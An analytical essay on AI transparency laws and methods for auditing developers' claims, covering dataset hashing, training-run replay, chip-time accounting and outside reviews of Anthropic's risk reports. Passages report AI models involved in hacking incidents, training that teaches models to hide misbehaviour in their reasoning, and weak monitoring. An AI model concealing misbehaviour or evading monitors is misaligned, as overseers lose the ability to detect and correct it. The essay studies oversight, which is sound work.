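If the judges apply strict scrutiny, the hardest First Amendment test for a law to pass, the argument against California's training-data law could also defeat the state's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A lawyer on California's side, quoted in the article, expects the state to win. The Knight Institute filed a brief supporting the training-data law, arguing that a few large companies control what the public knows about AI systems (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

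### Whether any developer has changed its training

None of these audits, court documents or news reports names a developer that changed its data, its training methods or a release date because of a documentation mandate. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the auditors graded documents and did not compare how companies trained before and after the laws. Companies also have good reason to keep such changes quiet. If one announced that it had dropped a dataset rather than declare it, authors would ask which of its older models had used that dataset.

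The changes known so far concern the paperwork. The Apertus team met Blankvoort and colleagues, acknowledged the problems they had found and promised to fix them in its next summary. The other three providers the researchers contacted had not replied when the paper was written.

#### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has much stronger powers than the FDA has used against sponsors of clinical trials. If a company ignores a formal request, the Commission can repeat it and fine the company if it still doesn't answer. The Commission can also test a model itself, order a provider to take specific measures, and fine it up to 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million for breaking the rules. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined any provider.

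The Commission's August requests went beyond training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that it had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. In the following months, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many safety incidents they had recently had, where these affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor.

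The question about changes in practice is the closest any regulator has come to asking about conduct. The answers will be self-reported, and the public may never see them. If the companies did change their practices, the incidents and bad publicity may have been enough to prompt the changes without a duty to report.

### Models below the computing threshold

Some of the heavier duties depend on how much computing power a developer used. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations in California and New York, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

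If Anthropic counts operations as the statute does, those models are not "frontier models" in California, so Anthropic would not have to publish an SB 53 transparency report when it releases one or cover them in its published safety framework. The statement concerns most of its models, not all, so the company presumably still has at least one above the threshold, which would make it a frontier developer that has to publish a framework. But a rival that always stayed just below 10²⁶ operations could build comparable models without having to publish either document. It could still publish the same reports voluntarily, as several companies did before the law.

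The EU's lower threshold covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and the Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. The lower threshold's advantage could shrink quickly, because Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, which is below the EU's threshold too. The EU's training-data summary and AB 2013 don't have this problem because both apply to much smaller models.

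Better algorithms are enough to explain Kaplan's statement, and a single model above the line brings the company under the law, so the statement isn't evidence that Anthropic held its models under the limit to avoid paperwork. Avoidance would show up as an unusual number of models just below 10²⁶, much as p-hacking shows up as too many results just past the significance threshold. But there are too few models for that test, and companies seldom publish their compute figures. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high, so outsiders can't reliably tell which models cross the line. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders that asks the EU to build the capacity to check what companies declare about computing power and test results.

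### Why a company might prefer a vague summary

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer can face more risk from an honest disclosure than from a poor one. Under AB 2013, the likely penalty is $2,500 per violation through California's general unfair competition law, and a private person can sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure. Copyright claims are far more expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, for downloading their books from pirate libraries. At that rate, a company that named 1,000 pirated books in its filing would help prove a claim worth $3 million.

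The settlement concerned pirated copies, and courts are still deciding when training on lawfully obtained books infringes copyright. So companies that used legally risky data have the strongest incentive to be vague. This also helps explain why the best summaries come from developers who used public or licensed data, since they risk less by being specific.

EU fines are large enough to change this calculation, but mainly for companies that file nothing. A missing summary is easy to prove. To fine a company for a vague one, the Commission would have to show that it was not "sufficiently detailed", which is a matter of judgement. The cheapest response is therefore to file a vague summary, and the counts and grades show the largest companies doing this. The Commission could weaken this incentive by rejecting summaries that omit something the template plainly asks for, such as the name of a crawler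 or the main websites it copied.

Blanket declarations are another safe choice. Shen and colleagues note that when the United States required food makers to label sesame, more products began to list it, because over-reporting was less risky than leaving it out. Declaring that data "may be protected by copyright" is similarly safe, but this is true of almost any large collection of web pages, so readers can't use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

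Even accurate labels change what developers do only if customers can switch to another model. If every good model has trained on the same copyrighted news articles, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Shen and colleagues would therefore design disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab already does this, but its ranking may not embarrass a company whose main competitors also got a C or a D.

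Orr makes a different objection, that a list of datasets shows what a company used but not why. Engineers make many small decisions, such as which pages a crawler visits first, that can tilt the data towards older, well-connected, English-language sites. Companies write their documentation afterwards as a tidy account in which these decisions no longer look like choices, so more detail of the same kind would not fix the problem.

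Orr is right about bias, but for copyright, an author needs to know whether her novel is in the data much more than she needs to know the company's reasons. The EU also asks for reasons in the confidential technical documentation, so Orr's objection applies mostly to the public record. Whether the confidential record is any better depends on whether engineers write down their reasons at the time or a legal team reconstructs them later.

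## Which records can an outsider check?

An auditor checking a developer's filing has to find out whether its statements are true and whether it leaves anything out. She can test a statement by asking for the material behind it and comparing the two. To find an omission, she needs a list of what the filing should contain, written at least partly by someone other than the developer.

If a developer publishes only the best of ten benchmark scores, that score would still pass an outsider's check, and the other nine will be discovered only if someone else counted them. Similarly, comparing a clinical trial's paper with its registry entry can reveal outcome switching but not a trial that nobody registered.

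Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own records. In July 2026 it disclosed three hacking incidents, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and left the search to AI agents, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review, and the company found nothing else as severe. The July announcement may have described all three incidents accurately, so checking them would not have exposed the fourth.

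### How the design of a record helps or hinders a check

The date of a record matters for both tests. A developer that writes the record after a run already knows which facts are embarrassing. An entry filed at the start stays on the list whether or not the run succeeds, so a registry of such entries would include abandoned runs. Economists who registered their experiments late could leave out the disappointing ones, and a developer that registered only finished models could do the same.

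Fixed fields, such as a date, a number or a choice from a list, are easier to check than free text. Software can find blank fields, and a regulator can compare companies' answers. When psychologists filled in a form that asked for the criteria behind their conclusions, almost all of them gave criteria. A free-text box invites answers like Microsoft's statement that it follows all relevant laws. But a form covers only what its designers thought to include.

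Some of the decisions that most affect a safety test look like technical details. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, gives an example from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused dangerous requests, so it was unclear whether it could have carried them out. OpenAI counted the refusals as successes, treating the model as capable but unwilling. OpenAI partly disclosed this cautious choice, but nothing in the document distinguishes it from routine method. A company that counted refusals as failures could make the model look much safer with the same answers.

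Martino Lena argues that the EU's code of practice leaves developers to define which decisions are worth disclosing. She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps that require such decisions, and that developers identify where each of their decisions falls on it. The office would specify where it wants a justification, but not what the developer should decide. A question such as "How did you count refusals?" would fit on one line, and the answers would be easy to compare.

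Outsiders also need access to a record's earlier versions. Auditors could trace changes to the registered outcomes of clinical trials because ClinicalTrials.gov keeps dated versions of each entry. Companies publish their training-data summaries on their own websites, where they can replace a file, and a reader who didn't save the old copy has nothing to compare with the new one.

Publishing a record lets people check it against their own evidence, such as a website owner's server logs of a crawler's visits. A regulator can see more detail but has fewer people to check it and may not know what to look for. It therefore makes sense to publish the facts that many people could test, and to show a regulator those that can only be tested with access to a company's systems.

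Neither audience can check much if the company has deleted its logs. An auditor could then only compare the company's documents with each other, and a company that lied carefully would make them consistent.

### How inspectors check drug-safety laboratories

The case of Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT) showed that safety-test records can be false. In the 1970s the company, based near Chicago, ran a large share of US animal safety tests for makers of drugs, pesticides and other chemicals. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, became suspicious of one of its rat studies. Investigators found that animals had died in large numbers in badly kept rooms, that staff had replaced dead animals without recording it, and that some reports gave results for tests nobody had done. The notes repeatedly used the abbreviation TBD, for "too badly decomposed". In 1983 a jury convicted three former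 IBT officials of fraud.

Regulators had accepted IBT's finished reports for years. Gross and his colleagues needed the working records to see that the reports did not match what had happened to the animals.

The FDA responded with its Good Laboratory Practice rules, published in December 1978 and in force from June 1979. They apply to safety studies that companies submit to the agency. Before a study starts, the laboratory must have an approved written protocol, and the study director must sign and date every later change and give a reason. Staff must record observations as they make them and keep the original entry readable when they correct it. The laboratory must keep its raw data, which the rules define as the worksheets, notes and other original records that someone would need to reconstruct the report.

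A quality assurance unit, separate from the people running the study, inspects the work in progress. It also keeps a master schedule of every study in the building, with its start date, sponsor and current status. An outside inspector can pick a study from that schedule instead of accepting the laboratory's choice, then try to rebuild the report's figures from the raw data. The schedule could be incomplete, but the inspector can check it against invoices, staff hours and animal purchases, which are harder to fake together. If a laboratory refuses inspection, the FDA won't consider its study.

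Some laboratories still cheat. In 2021 the FDA told drug companies to repeat studies by two Indian contractors, Panexcell and Synchron, because it could not trust their data. More recently the agency warned about outside testing facilities that falsified drug data, according to *This Week at FDA*, a newsletter from a society of regulatory professionals. There is no good way to count the frauds the rules prevented, but the rules help inspectors find fraud and give the agency a simple penalty.

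An equivalent rule for training runs would make developers keep the training logs, the scoring code, samples of what the scoring process received, and checkpoints from several stages. The equivalent of the master schedule would be a list of every run above some size. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random examples would have caught Anthropic's scoring error, and anyone with those samples could have run that check. The AI Office can already demand documents and test models, but it can obtain only records that still exist.

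### Fixing a document with a hash

A developer that is willing to commit to a plan but not to publish it can use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint that is always the same for the same file. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. If someone changes a single comma in the file, the new fingerprint looks unrelated to the old one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 fingerprint, or to work back from a fingerprint to an unknown file.

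A developer could use one as follows:

1. Before the run, it writes down its plan, for example which danger tests it will run, how many times, and what score would stop a release.
2. It adds a long random string to the file, because otherwise a rival could guess likely plans, hash each one and look for a match.
3. It computes the fingerprint and files it with a registry that stamps the date.
4. After release, it gives the auditor the plan and the random string. The auditor computes the fingerprint again and compares it with the registered one.

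If the two fingerprints match, the developer wrote that plan by that date and hasn't altered it since. The match isn't evidence that the developer followed the plan, and it doesn't rule out other plans. A company could write 20 versions with different danger thresholds, file all 20 fingerprints, and reveal only the version that suits the result. The registry can prevent this by publishing how many fingerprints each company has filed and requiring the company to reveal the plan behind each one.

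A developer can also hash a dataset, using a Merkle tree. The developer hashes each document, then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats until one fingerprint represents the whole collection. To show that a particular document was in a collection of a billion, the developer reveals about 30 fingerprints, totaling less than a kilobyte, and nothing about the other documents. The hashing takes little compute, since one processor core hashing 2 gigabytes a second would process 40 terabytes, or roughly 10 trillion tokens of text, in under six hours.

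Registering a dataset's fingerprint would be of only limited help with copyright. A novel saved with different line breaks has a different fingerprint, so an author can't find her book by hashing her own copy. She needs an auditor who can search the text itself. The auditor can then use the fingerprint to confirm that the dataset is the one the developer registered, not a cleaned-up version.

Engineers can protect a running log in a similar way by including in each entry the fingerprint of the one before. If somebody later deletes or rewrites an entry, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The company would have to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every week or so, because otherwise it could change an entry and recompute all the later fingerprints.

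### Replaying parts of a training run

A developer could fingerprint one dataset and train the real model on another. To check for this, an auditor can repeat part of the training. The idea comes from proof-of-learning, a 2021 proposal for settling who owns a model. The owner saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next to test the claimed history. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adapted this method to the harder question of which data a developer used.

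In one scheme, the developer hands over the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The auditor picks a stretch of training, loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the same data in the same order, and compares the resulting parameters with the next stored checkpoint. The two won't match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The auditor therefore divides the distance between them by the average distance the parameters moved during the stretch, and accepts the stretch if the result is below a set tolerance. For example, if the parameters moved about 100 units and the replay ended 2 units away, the error is 0.02.

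#### How much replay is enough

Suppose an auditor divides a run into 100 stretches, of which the developer has falsified 5, and replays 20 chosen at random. She misses the fraud only if all 5 false stretches are among the 80 she left alone. Her chance of hitting at least one is therefore

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.68.

To reach 95 per cent, she would have to replay 45 stretches. Replaying even 20 takes a fifth of the computing power of the original run, which is too much for the largest models.

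Using shorter stretches reduces the computation the auditor needs, because her chance of finding a false one depends mostly on how many she replays and hardly at all on how long each one is. If she divides the same run into 1,000 stretches, of which 50 are false, replaying 20 still gives her a 65 per cent chance of hitting at least one, using 2 per cent of the training computation. But the developer then has to store more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, a checkpoint from which training can restart takes about 12 terabytes, at 12 bytes per parameter, so 1,000 of them would take 12 petabytes. To avoid storing so much, Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could ask the developer to redo a chosen stretch and save closer checkpoints, then verify those in the same way, until the piece she has to replay is small enough.

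An outsider who replays stretches of training can choose only from the runs the developer gave her. However many stretches she replays, she will never sample a run the developer left out entirely.

#### Cheaper checks and ways to cheat

Choi and colleagues also found a quick test that an auditor can apply to every stretch of training. A model predicts text it has just trained on better than text it has never seen, and this advantage peaks immediately afterwards and then fades. The auditor takes 1 per cent of the text that supposedly belongs to each stretch and checks that the advantage jumps at the right checkpoint, which doesn't happen with invented checkpoints. Together with the check on data order described below, this takes about 1.3 per cent of the computation used in the original training, not counting any replay.

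A dishonest developer could try to work backwards from the finished model, by picking starting parameters close to the final ones or constructing data that pushes the parameters where it wants them. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues make the starting parameters and the order of the data depend on a fingerprint of the dataset. Changing one letter of the dataset changes both, so the developer can't tailor the data to checkpoints it already has.

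They tested these methods mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They then simulated several frauds:

- *Joining two runs together.* The parameters jumped abruptly at the join, and the model showed no memory of the text from before it.
- *Inventing checkpoints between two real ones.* A developer could choose them so that the error rate looked normal, but they failed the memory test.
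- *Claiming more data than it had used.* The memory test separated honest stretches from those where the developer had skipped as little as 5 per cent.
- *Adding undeclared data.* The memory test found nothing, because the auditor can't test text she doesn't know about. When the undeclared text amounted to 5 per cent extra computer code in one stretch, replay did expose it, and an unusually large change in the parameters pointed to the stretch.

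The method is weakest at detecting undeclared additions to the training data, the kind of fraud that matters most for copyright. Choi and colleagues say it can't catch a modest amount of data added in a few places, and so can't yet detect copyright violations. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in 75 million of a 10-trillion-token dataset.

The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its training data during training, so nobody can fingerprint that data in advance. The accidental pressure on written reasoning at Google and Anthropic happened during reinforcement learning, so replay would currently miss one of the practices that safety researchers worry about most. An auditor needs the company's data, parameters and code, plus similar hardware, although a secure computing cluster that both sides trust would reduce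 the risk of leaks. The scheme lets a developer add its own random number to the fingerprint so that it can run several experiments on one dataset, but it has no way to track how many the developer runs.

Verde, a protocol published in 2025 by researchers at the company Gensyn, deals with the rounding problem by fixing the order of the arithmetic so that different chips produce identical results. If two parties disagree about a run, they compare fingerprints of their results at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. For a million steps this takes about 20 comparisons, and a referee then recomputes only the disputed operation. Exact matching also removes the tolerance within which someone could hide a small change.

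In the same year Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed how to make a language model's output exactly repeatable, though the model runs more slowly. In principle, an auditor could use this method to regenerate the text a model produced during reinforcement learning. Developers would have to build such methods into their training software before a run began, and they have little reason to accept slower training unless a law or a customer requires it.

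### Accounting for chip time

An unrecorded run still uses chips. An auditor who knows how many chips a developer has can add up the chip time the declared work should have used and subtract it from the total available. This table uses invented figures for a developer with 100,000 chips over 90 days.

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Capacity (100,000 × 24 × 90) | 216 |
| Main training run (60,000 chips for 50 days) | 72 |
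| Other declared runs | 40 |
| Answering customers' requests | 65 |
| Maintenance and idle time | 17 |
| Unexplained | 22 |

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the unexplained 22 million chip-hours could hold a run of

22,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The gap might also be sloppy bookkeeping. To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the accounts would have to be accurate to about 7 million chip-hours, or 3 per cent of capacity. Smaller experiments would disappear into the margin of error, and so would most of the abandoned runs that bear on selective reporting.

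An outsider can check some of a developer's figures against other companies' records. Cloud companies bill for rented chips, utilities meter electricity, and chip makers know what they sold. A developer that falsified its logs would have to make them agree with all of these records. But it could still hide some of its computing by renting chips through a subsidiary or in a country whose companies won't cooperate.

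Before his work with Choi, Shavit had sketched a more direct approach, in which the chips themselves occasionally save a snapshot of the parameters they are working on. An inspector would pick chips at random and ask the developer which declared run each snapshot came from. This changes what the inspector samples from, because the list of chips comes from sales records and not from the developer's account of its runs. Suppose a hidden run occupies 5 per cent of the chips. An inspector who examines 60 chips has a chance of

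1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

of finding at least one that belongs to it. Someone would have to add the snapshot feature to the chips and keep track of where they go, which is a much larger undertaking than reading a company's electricity bills.

### What a reviewer learned from withheld material

Outside reviewers have seen some of what AI companies leave out of their public documents. Anthropic published a redacted version of its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. Three METR researchers read the internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October. Misalignment here means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend.

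The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had cut from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a reader could have checked every sentence of that version and still come away with too favourable an impression.

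Jurkovic and colleagues had access only to the internal report, not the records behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither. In response to its comments, the reviewers made only minor wording changes, clarifications and an improvement in method.

METR had much more access for a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's section on whether AI might automate AI research. METR concluded that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public and private wording on a related point, which differed. In public, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, its central estimate was just under two. It thought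 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Neither version is false, but the public one omitted the uncertainty in Anthropic's estimate.

The public can't repeat METR's check, however. According to a redaction statement in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and list what it could not discuss. Readers now have to trust METR, which doesn't sell models, instead of Anthropic.

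METR's earlier reviews suggest that this trust has some value. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that Anthropic's cuts were justified on balance and accurately marked. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received five passages missing from the public text and judged the cuts against four criteria. Two months later, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected to the survey's small size. It agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

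Readers of a summary can't find a mistake like the survey error, and reviewers can find it only if they see the survey answers. A redaction statement helps with another kind of omission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents inside four companies, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text. Regulators could require such a statement from any outside reviewer, and it would take almost no extra work.

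### Registering runs and auditing companies

The United States came close to requiring advance notice of large training runs. In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report planned or ongoing runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the next six months, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly separately proposed a national registry of large models in 2023. These proposals were aimed more at government oversight of powerful models than at selective reporting, but a registry could help with both.

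A useful entry could be short. At the start of a run, the developer would file the date, the planned computing power, the checkpoint it was building on, and fingerprints of the dataset and the test plan. At the end, it would add whether it finished or abandoned the run and a fingerprint of the final parameters. When releasing a model, the developer would list the runs that led to it. The public could count the runs without learning how any of them worked, and an auditor could later ask for the documents behind the fingerprints.

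#### Cost

Developers run many small experiments, and registering all of them would waste time. A size threshold would limit the number. A company that uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations a year can carry out at most 300 runs of 10²⁴ or larger. If an engineer needs an hour to register each run and another to close it, that is 600 hours a year, about a third of a full-time job. To stop a developer from splitting a large run into small ones, the registry would have to treat training that continues from a checkpoint as part of the same run, much as California counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold.

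The cost of auditing is much less certain. Checking fingerprints and chip accounts is cheap, but reading logs requires staff who could earn far more at the companies they inspect.

#### Secrecy

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how the company keeps commercially sensitive and dangerous details from the public but offers outside evaluators deep access and lets them publish their reasoning and conclusions. A run's existence and date are much less sensitive than a training method, and a registry could still keep them sealed until the developer releases the model. The amount of computing power used is more sensitive than the date, since rivals might learn from it how efficient a company has become, but a regulator could see the figure without publishing it.

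#### Capture

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work inside the bank. Anthropic also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own safety teams inside AI companies.

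*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants.

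METR's published criticism is some evidence against capture, since a reviewer that wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to call the company's evidence inadequate twice in a year. Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the companies they assess or depend on them financially. But METR lacks the authority of bank supervisors, who have legal powers, or of an FDA inspector, whose agency can reject a study. In October, METR had to accept a possible veto. Its access is also voluntary, so the company can end it. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute before release, only days before it promised to embed outside evaluators.

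A contract alone doesn't make a tester independent either. IBT was an outside laboratory, but the companies whose products it tested were its customers. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which hired and paid their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund, and had technicians repeat a sample of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution.

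The Gujarat result is better evidence on whether checking records changes conduct than anything from the trial registries, because the researchers assigned the treatment at random. But pollution is easier to measure than a model's safety, and the researchers had hundreds of plants to compare. The practical equivalent for AI companies would be a levy on developers to pay for auditors the regulator chooses.

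#### Nothing yet to audit

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor who certified a model as safe would therefore be certifying a judgement. Cotra wants the underlying evidence made public because researchers need it to develop standards.

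An auditor can already establish how many large runs a developer carried out, when it changed a danger threshold, what information its scoring process had access to, and how often it ran a test before reporting the score. These facts don't show whether a model is safe, but they make it harder for a developer to present a favourable selection of the evidence as the whole.

### Which designs expose which practices

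The table assumes that somebody actually carries out the check. "Penalised reasoning" means training that teaches a model not to mention its misbehaviour.

| Design | Undisclosed data | Leaked test questions | Selective scores | Penalised reasoning | Unrecorded runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary written at release | Rarely, because categories are too broad | No | No | No | No |
| Registered fingerprint of the dataset and test plan | Once an auditor can search the data | Once an auditor can search the data | Departures from the plan, if the developer must open every fingerprint | No | No |
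| Registry entry at the start of each large run | No | No | Number of large runs behind a model, but not repeated tests | No | Yes, if something independent reveals missing entries |
| Log with a locked version history | Later changes to the declared data | Dates can rule out some leaks | Changes to tests and thresholds | Changes to the scoring rules, if engineers log them | No |
| Log of attempts kept by the test's operator | No | No | Yes, if the questions are private | No | No |
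| Replay of stored stretches | Large additions only | Rarely | No | Not yet, because it excludes reinforcement learning | No |
| Chip-time accounting | No | No | No | No | Large runs only |
| Inspector with access to raw logs and data | Yes, if the logs are complete | Yes, including near-copies | Tests on the company's own systems | Yes, if the logs include what the scoring process received | Only with chip records to compare |
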